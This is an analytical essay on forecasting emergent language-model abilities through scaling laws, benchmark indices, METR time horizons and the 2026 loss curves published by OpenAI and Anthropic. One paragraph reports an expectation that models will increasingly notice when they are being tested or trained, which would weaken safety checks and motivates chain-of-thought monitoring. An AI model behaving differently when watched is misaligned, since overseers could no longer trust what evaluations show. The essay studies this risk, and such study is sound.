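When Du and colleagues rescored the two exams by the probability given to the right answer, the results also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement was not real progress. The score adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each option and the truth, so lower is better. On a four-option exam, a model that knows nothing about the questions scores 1.5 if it always puts all its confidence in option A, and 0.75 if it gives each option equal probability. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 may therefore show only that a model has become less sure of its guesses.

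Du and colleagues suspect that this explains LaMDA's smooth curves. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model scored above chance on the four tasks Schaeffer and colleagues plotted, though they had to guess how the published scores had been scaled.

This is good evidence that crude scoring does not explain every threshold, though it is weaker than it first appears. Du and colleagues applied the continuous measures only to the exams, so crude scoring could still explain the threshold on the word problems, where answers had to match exactly. The 28 smaller models they trained stayed close to chance on all four tests, so the position of the threshold depends on three runs.

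The curve also bends at a loss of 2.2, and scores climb gradually after that. A developer who kept testing would have time to notice the climb, but could not have predicted it from models with higher loss. Once someone has found the bend, a scaling law can estimate which later models trained on the same data will pass it. The 2.2 figure does not apply to models that use different data or a different way of splitting text into tokens.

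### Flat averages can hide opposite trends

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for changes in performance where the scaling curve looks flat. They tested 56 models on six multiple-choice datasets and sorted the questions by how well the smaller models did on them. They measured performance as the squared difference between 1 and the right answer's share of the probability given to all the options.

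Performance on hard questions first got worse with scale and then improved. Performance on easy questions improved, got worse and then improved for good. The average hardly changed while performance was improving on one group and getting worse on the other. It began to rise sharply at roughly the scale where performance on the easy questions began its final improvement.

A larger model can do worse than a smaller one because it has learned only part of what a question requires. One of the hard MMLU questions asks which way heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". The smaller models gave that answer an average probability of 0.18 and gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't". A model that knows some physics but overlooks that word will do worse here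 than one that guesses.

The sorting may exaggerate the pattern, though. When models score near chance, a question can count as easy just because its answer matches a bias that many small models share, such as favouring a certain letter. As that bias strengthens with scale and then fades, scores on the "easy" questions would rise and then fall, and scores on the "hard" ones would fall and then rise, without any change in what the models know about the subject. Under both this explanation and the one about negation, a flat average is weak evidence that performance on individual questions isn't changing.

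Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting method. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted one curve to the easy third of the questions and another to the hard third, averaged the two and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU this predicted the coming rise, which a standard S-shaped fit missed. But they had located the threshold by eye, after seeing the larger models, and they chose the shapes of their curves to suit the pattern they had seen. More flexible curves forecast badly. Their main version also forecast badly on MMLU when they cut off the data at models trained with 2.0 × 10^22 operations instead of 3.2 × 10^22. A forecaster working before the jump would not have known which version to trust.

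### Training the same model twice can give different abilities

Wei and colleagues, like most researchers, had only one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in their seed, the number that determines a network's random starting parameters and the order in which it sees the data. They used 200 seeds for each size, taught the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

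At many network sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that mostly failed, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and their accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. In a similar counting task, Zhao and colleagues could pick one seed that showed a sharp jump and another that showed nearly steady improvement, with the rest of the training unchanged.

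In an invented example, a model's chance of learning a skill is 30 per cent at the smallest size, 45 per cent at the next and 60 per cent at the largest. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 23 per cent chance of seeing only the largest succeed, which looks like an ability emerging at that size. The chance of seeing some model fail where a smaller one succeeded is 35 per cent. In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks got wider because the share of successful runs dipped, even though the successful runs kept improving.

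The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. So the difference between a network that can add long numbers and one that can't is real, although the size at which a particular series of models gains the ability depends partly on chance.

Size still affects what a network can learn. In the addition task, successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Networks with a single layer never learned to count beyond the lengths they had trained on, however wide they were. A developer who looked at only one run per size could easily mistake an unlucky run for a limit set by the network's size.

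Training large language models from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a trained model with half a billion parameters, randomised its last layers and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the 80 runs scored near zero because they failed to give a valid answer. At 10 per cent, scores split between near zero and 25 per cent or more, where 25 per cent is the score expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, every run scored at about chance level or better. A model three times as large did so at 10 per cent. Much of the ability that appeared was therefore answering in the required format.

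Their grammar experiment involved full training runs, though the networks were small and the sentences artificial. The networks had to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The training examples fit two rules: move the main verb to the front, which is correct English, or move whichever verb comes first. Three-layer networks scored around 70 per cent on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

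Across the 80 language-model runs, the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster, while the loss on MMLU questions formed separate ones. The training loss therefore gave little sign of which runs had learned to handle the exam, which is the most important result for anyone hoping to predict abilities from a loss curve. Du and colleagues, by contrast, found that models with equal loss had roughly equal scores. They trained only one model for each combination of size and data, but the agreement between their models suggests that luck matters less in full-scale training and on broad exams. Nobody has repeated a frontier training run often enough to know whether this is also true of rarer skills.

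### Choosing the right score beforehand

Partial credit can make a jump foreseeable, but only if somebody chooses a suitable measure before it happens. The choice is fairly obvious for addition, where an answer with four of five digits right is closer to correct than one with two, but not for other tasks. When Wu and Lo scored a word-unscrambling task by edit distance, performance improved at first and then levelled off, and the edit-distance score tracked the number of perfect answers poorly. Wei and colleagues had found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss on the right answer improved even among small models with flat scores, but they could not tell from this at what size the scores would rise.

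Researchers can usually find a measure that rises smoothly after the fact, just as Schaeffer and colleagues could find measures that jumped. A fairer test of their view would be to choose the measure now and use it to predict when the next models will pass a stated level. Developers can do this for dangerous tasks they have already thought of.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 blog post, compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises suddenly. A coach who measures the height of the jumps can tell that success is getting closer. For many real tasks, though, nobody knows what to measure, because people may not know how to break a complex task into simpler parts until someone has solved it.

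The all-or-nothing score would still matter even if another score measured partial progress perfectly. A program that fails at two of its twenty steps is of little use to someone who needs it to work, and an attacker gains little from a break-in that stops two steps short. For a safety decision, partial credit is useful as a warning that AI systems may soon be able to complete the whole task.

Users and attackers may also need different levels of reliability. A user who gets one attempt at the 20-step task needs a reliability of about 0.97 per step for an even chance of success. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts and needs only one to work has an 8 per cent chance of success at a reliability of 0.70 per step and a 69 per cent chance at 0.80. At 0.80, a test of single attempts would show a success rate of only 1 per cent. The attacker's chance of success rises just as steeply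 as the user's, but it does so at a lower reliability per step, so a developer who scores only single attempts will notice the attacker's jump too late.

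## How well can new abilities be forecast?

Most forecasts of a model's test score take two steps. A scaling law converts the planned computation into a loss, and a second curve, which the forecaster fits to smaller models, converts the loss into a score. The second curve often has an S shape:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − M)))

L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, and a is the difference between b and the highest achievable score. M is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between those two scores, and k sets how steeply the score rises.

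A small error in the predicted loss can become a large error in the predicted score, even if the second curve, which converts loss to score, is perfect. For ten times Chinchilla's computation, the printed version of the Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.86 and the corrected version predicts 1.92. On an invented exam with b = 25, a = 65, k = 10 and M = 1.90, those losses give scores of 64 and 54 per cent.

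OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known early success. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss almost exactly from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted directly from computation, rather than from loss, how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Those forecasts used models with at most a thousandth of the computation, and most were close, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, where results from small models are least useful for forecasting.

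The same document includes a trend that would have led to a wrong forecast. The hindsight neglect task tests whether a model can judge if someone was right to take a bet, regardless of how the bet turned out. Among several earlier models, the larger ones had done worse on this task, but GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly.

### How often the second step works

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from the study by Gadre and colleagues that had found clear trends in combined scores. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly enough for a simple curve to fit. The other 28 failed in five ways:

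- Inverse: models got worse as they improved at predicting text.
- Nonmonotonic: scores changed direction along the way.
- Noisy: scores improved but scattered too widely for a reliable fit.
- Trendless: scores showed no relation to loss.
- Breakthrough: scores rose along a curve, such as an S shape, that is hard to extrapolate from its early part.

A forecaster also has to choose which text to measure loss on, and that choice can reverse a result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of conversational question answering. When they measured loss on C4 text, the RedPajama models reached good scores sooner as loss fell, but when they measured it on computer code, the C4 models did. This is probably because RedPajama contains code and C4 has very little, so a C4 model has to be stronger in other ways to predict code equally well.

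Changes to the experiment can also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared two research teams' results on ten shared tasks and found clearly different trends on three. Scores on a common-sense quiz followed a clean curve in one team's results but changed direction in the other's, where the questions had fewer answer options. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one team's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

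That last case suggests that the 39 per cent figure partly reflects how researchers run these experiments. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may raise it, and the 2026 work on small-scale experiments, also led by Lourie, found that poor tuning can hide a scaling law completely. The figure also counts each task separately, and deviations on single tasks can cancel out when results are averaged.

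Du and colleagues found that models trained on the same data score about the same at equal loss, which makes the relation between loss and scores look much tighter. Lourie and colleagues report that Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found this holds even when the models differ in training settings, network design or how they split text into tokens. A developer could therefore estimate what a large model can do at a certain loss by testing a smaller model that was trained longer to reach the same loss.

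Two models with equal loss on the same data can get equal scores even on a task where scores move erratically as loss falls, because both are at the same point on the curve. But a forecaster needs the part of the curve below the lowest loss any model has reached, where there is no model to test. Lourie and colleagues rely on the correspondence between loss and scores in their experiments, yet they say that the abilities are often hard to know in advance. The correspondence also requires the same training data, which excludes comparisons between different developers' models, and between successive models whenever the developer changes the data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' result concerns pretraining, so it leaves open what post-training will add.

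### Learning from other people's models

A single family of models usually has three to five sizes, too few to show the shape of a curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) got more points by pooling results from about 100 public models from many developers. But developers get different amounts of ability from the same computation, so Ruan and colleagues assumed that test scores depend on a few underlying abilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into those abilities.

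They checked the first assumption on 77 models from 21 families, using eight standard benchmarks in areas including knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Three weighted combinations of the scores accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation between models. The first, close to an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80 per cent alone. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

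Call a model's values on these combinations S. Within a family, S rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation, C:

S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between model families, but the score on a harder task follows the same S-shaped curve in S for all of them. Two models with the same S should therefore get the same score, even if one needed ten times as much computation to reach that S.

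Ruan and colleagues tested this by fitting the curves to weaker models and predicting how stronger ones would score. On several tasks that others had called emergent, they could predict the later rise using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. With more models on the plot, scores that had seemed to jump followed a smooth curve. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. Programming ability mattered most for this prediction. The results they predicted already existed, but they also published their fitted curves so that the curves could be tested on later models.

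This is strong evidence that much of what models can do varies together, but it is less useful for forecasting an ability that varies separately. The figure of 97 per cent describes eight tests that researchers already used, and S could miss a skill that none of them draws on. The forecaster also cannot fit the last curve until some models have begun to succeed at the target task.

### Bringing an ability forward

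Forecasting is harder when no existing model does better than chance on a task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial solution. Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on examples of the task, makes the ability appear in weaker models. With more examples, even weaker models could learn it.

They worked with copies of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, that its developers had saved during training. For each amount of fine-tuning data, they fitted a line that stays flat until the loss falls to a point E and climbs from there. E depended on the number of examples, D, roughly as

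E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

where k, α and C are fitted constants. Snell and colleagues then reduced D to the few examples that a user might include in a prompt. The formula gave them the loss at which a model should start to succeed without any fine-tuning, although none of the models behind the fit could do so.

On four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems, Snell and colleagues predicted the loss to within 0.1, and often much more closely. In some cases the method worked with models trained with only a quarter of the computation at which the ability appears. But an error of 0.1 can be as large as the improvement from quadrupling the computation. By Chinchilla's published formula, doubling both the parameters and the data of a model with 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens takes four times the computation and lowers its loss by about 0.10.

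A fourfold increase in computation is also small compared with the thousandfold increase over which OpenAI forecast programming scores. OpenAI could forecast that far because its small models already solved some of the problems. Once a score has started to improve, forecasters can often extrapolate it over a large increase in computation. Before then, forecasts have been shown to work only up to a few times more computation, and only for a task that someone has identified and collected examples for.

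The forecast also gives only the point at which ordinary prompting will work. The experiments show that someone who can fine-tune the model gets the ability earlier, so for an openly released model, a safety team needs to know that earlier point.

### Reading more than the average loss

Two methods from 2026 use information that averaging discards. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuNeu, a small neural network trained to forecast the score curves of language models. Its inputs are a model's scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. Its training examples came from 144 public runs, each tested on 66 tasks. Given the first fifth of a run it had not seen, NeuNeu predicted the rest.

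NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for S-shaped curves of the kind described at the start of this section. The curves had an advantage in this comparison, because Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss. NeuNeu also did better on model families and tasks that were not in its training data. Its uncertainty estimates were sound, since ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of the results contained 77.6 per cent.

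An error of two points is less impressive on hard exams, where scores barely varied because many of the models were small. The table below gives errors in percentage points, and its second column shows the error from always guessing the models' average score on the task.

| Task | Guessing the average | S-shaped curve | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
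| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

The forecasts are excellent on HellaSwag, but on BoolQ they are only slightly better than forecasts that ignore the model. This is a test of short-range forecasting, since going from a fifth of the way through a single model's training run to its end is only a fivefold increase in computation.

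Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, have the model read an expert's solution instead of writing its own. At each token, they record measures such as how highly the model ranked the expert's choice and how uncertain its prediction was. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the crucial step when given the earlier ones. This gives partial credit on tasks where nobody would know how to mark a failed attempt.

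Researchers tested 18 models on six difficult benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. A combination of measurements, chosen using four of the benchmarks, ranked the models on the other two with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. In a separate test, the method predicted later scores in a training run over an 18-fold increase in computation, with about half the error of existing methods.

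This looks like the most useful of the new methods for forecasting dangerous abilities, since experts could write out solutions to a task long before any model can complete it. But a good ranking only shows which of two models is better, not the score at which either becomes dangerous. Someone also still has to choose the task and know how to solve it.

### How ability indices and time horizons work

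Forecasters who care about AI progress in general often give up on single tasks and follow one number that summarises many. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how the research group built such an index for mathematics, on a scale comparable to its broader Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

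where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer program finds the values that best fit all the results together. With a = 1, a model with θ = 0 has an even chance on a question with b = 0 and a 12 per cent chance on one with b = 2. For a model with θ = 1, the chances are 73 and 27 per cent. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

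Because an index estimates test difficulty and model ability together, it can compare models that took different tests, and it keeps rising after the easier tests become useless. But like loss, it might hardly change when a model gains one dangerous skill.

The time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit evaluator METR, rates the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete by how long they take people. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success. Agents usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

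Even near the horizon, the length of a task is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and varied on the rest.

Multiplying the time a task takes a human by ten does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Even if time horizons double at regular intervals, the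 underlying progress may be uneven.

### How steady the trends have been

Both measures have risen for years without a long pause, which is the best argument that AI progress is predictable. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days. However, when Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and compared their predictions for the next six months, it found that progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index). The best fit used one straight line for earlier models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

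Nobody could have predicted that break by extending the earlier line. It came when developers changed their methods, using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computation on each answer. The fourth measure, in which models get only five attempts at unusual machine-learning puzzles and no outside tools, showed no break. Epoch AI suggests that the other three may reflect the programming and mathematics that developers train for, where a computer can check the answer.

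Small differences in growth rate soon produce large differences in the time horizon. If the time horizon doubles every 196 days, it grows 3.6-fold in a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before its November update, and at that rate the time horizon grows eightfold in a year.

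In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra forecast 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought the forecast was much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

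The measurements are also rough. For Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set contains few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had to estimate how long a person would need. A trend across models can be fairly reliable even when the individual measurements are not, but a surprising result for one model is hard to interpret.

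### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index, the AECI, which also draws on internal tests. The company's leading models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year on it. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, equivalent to five months of extra progress. METR put the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but it considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. When a model solves most of the long tasks, few failures remain for estimating the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

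Nine days later Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 point above the old line, within the normal scatter. Opus 4.7 belongs to a lower tier of models than Mythos, and there had been little time for Mythos to help build it. Extending the line in March would have given a good forecast of Opus 4.7's score in April but a very poor one of Mythos's.

The size of the break depended on where the analyst placed it. Anthropic calculated that if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, progress had become 1.86 times as fast. If it began with Opus 4.6, the factor was 4.28. Several explanations were possible:

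- A larger model. Mythos Preview may have gained from a one-time increase in size and pretraining computation. The trend should then return to its old slope from a higher level, and smaller models should stay near the old line, as Opus 4.7 did.
- Better research methods. Anthropic credited advances by its human researchers but gave no details. Such gains might or might not continue.
- AI assistance. If Anthropic's models had begun to speed up its research, the faster pace should last and perhaps increase.
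- The tests. Anthropic may have tuned its models towards its internal benchmarks, in which case an outside index would show a smaller jump.
- Chance. A single model above a line through eight others is weak evidence of a new trend.

Later models have made chance a much less likely explanation. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the second half of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news article on their findings, reports that the models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The 1.9 figure is close to Anthropic's lower estimate from April. If a pace of 4.28 times had lasted from February to October, the average over the year would have been about 3.2, which is outside the interval.

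*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. This is evidence against greater scale as the cause of the whole speed-up, although scale may still account for some of the April jump. METR guesses that AI assistance causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, while other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

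METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. According to Bot Mutiny, either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

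Long-range forecasts are very sensitive to these estimates. After METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought forward their forecast for AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected such AI soonest, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. All of them now think it will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

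### What a developer can foresee

A developer can forecast its next model's loss well and its average score on familiar tests fairly well. It can also forecast scores on many individual tests once those scores have begun to rise, sometimes across a thousandfold increase in computation. Over six months or a year, the overall level of ability will probably stay near the recent trend unless the training method changes.

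Forecasts are much weaker where a failed forecast would be most dangerous. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its next model will be able to break into a company's network unaided. It can collect examples, fine-tune its current model on them, and measure the probability the model assigns to each step of an expert's attack. This might predict the ability when it is still a few times the current computation away, with an error about as large as that lead. These methods can't predict an ability that the developer hasn't thought to test for.

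Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find, in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Progress on tasks with checkable answers had given little indication of how models would do on the design task.

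## What do OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves show, and could loss serve as a limit?

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. AI companies usually keep these figures secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admitted that publishing them shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent. He wants developers to compare their models by loss and to base common safety standards on it.

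OpenAI measured each model before post-training, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. Loss, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart (机器之心), gives the latest figures as 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model. The typical probability that a model assigned to the right token therefore rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for Astra and 48 per cent for the unreleased model.

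Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of his post, where he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 and adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He also expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing or training them, which would make the usual safety checks less reliable. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out.

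The Don't Worry About the Vase blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which abilities would fall where on the curve. Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2021. Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, but he could link that ability to that loss only after seeing the results. His forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't specify an ability, so it is as hard to refute as the strong scaling hypothesis.

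Pachocki agrees with Conjecture that the curve does not show which abilities come next, but he concludes that developers should set a limit on loss, which tracks general ability, because they cannot test for an ability that nobody has thought of. According to 机器之心, he also favors loss because a model can't reach the top of the scale as it can on a benchmark, and because developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning, which may bring its own risks.

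### Why did OpenAI's loss start to fall faster?

Two days later METR published an analysis of the curve, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It describes a fit of two straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors of roughly four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

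At the new rate, OpenAI's released models would reach a loss of 0.70 about five months after GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.68 about six months after it, in the spring of 2027. At the old rate, this would take roughly three to four years. The unreleased model is already nearly halfway from Astra to 0.70. The time developers have to agree on a limit therefore depends on why the rate changed and whether the cause will last.

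Faster research, perhaps with help from AI, may have caused the break. Pachocki writes that a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. If AI-assisted research is the cause, the faster rate could continue or increase.

Another possible explanation is a backlog of delayed work. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, recalls that reinforcement learning got most of the attention during this period. OpenAI may have left improvements to pretraining unused and then applied many of them within a few months. In that case, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used them up.

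OpenAI may also have used much more computation for pretraining. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation instead of release date. Such a plot could show whether OpenAI got a lower loss from the same computation or just did larger training runs.

The break could also be partly an artefact of the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. The change may therefore have hidden some early progress, making the flat stretch look flatter, but it came too early to explain a fall that began in 2026.

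Ord also points out that newer models train on more code, which could lower their loss on code without making them better in general. In a November 2026 study, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov calculated the losses of 19 open models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, which makes Ord's explanation less likely, though OpenAI's models may not show the same correlation.

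Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237. That is a further fall of 0.013 in at most about seven months, or at least 0.022 a year, which is somewhat faster than before. Anthropic's best unreleased model, which dates from November, has a loss of 0.225. Using it as the last point instead raises the rate to about 0.043 a year, but this exaggerates the change because the other models are dated by their release and this one is still waiting for release.

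These figures can't be directly compared with OpenAI's because each company used its own code. METR concludes that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that part of the difference may come from OpenAI's flat stretch before 2026. This fits the idea of a backlog at OpenAI. If AI assistance alone caused the break, a similar one should appear at Anthropic, where METR had found that AI was speeding up research. The backlog is probably part of the explanation, but the published data can't show how large a part.

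### Equal loss, unequal ability

The Anthropic curve came with a reply to Pachocki from the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that a limit based on loss would have serious drawbacks, the first being that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

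He compared the losses of several models with their scores on Anthropic's ability index, the AECI, to show how much this leaves out. The table adds the same models' scores on Epoch AI's public index, from *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the unofficial name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Loss on its developer's own code | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
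|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's loss fell by only 0.002 while the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. The two indices agree to within about two points, so these gaps don't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. The gaps are also too large to be noise. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for GPT-4.5 (131 to 139) and o3 (144 to 149) don't overlap.

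Pachocki could answer that GPT-4.5 never had the reinforcement learning that turned a similar base model into o3. GPT-4.5's lower loss may show how capable it could have become with the same post-training, and a limit on pretraining is meant to restrict that potential. This is a reasonable defence of loss as a measure of base models, but a limit of 0.89 would still have stopped OpenAI from building GPT-4.5 while letting it build o3, the more capable system.

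Loss and ability have also changed pace at different times. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. The writer nostalgebraist points out in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that only OpenAI sped up at first, and that Anthropic did so in late 2025. So OpenAI's index scores sped up while its loss was almost flat. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026, but METR found no matching break in the trend of Epoch AI's index or METR's own.

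nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's later speed-up came from the same advances in reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made in 2024. If so, METR's estimate that AI assistance causes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is too high.

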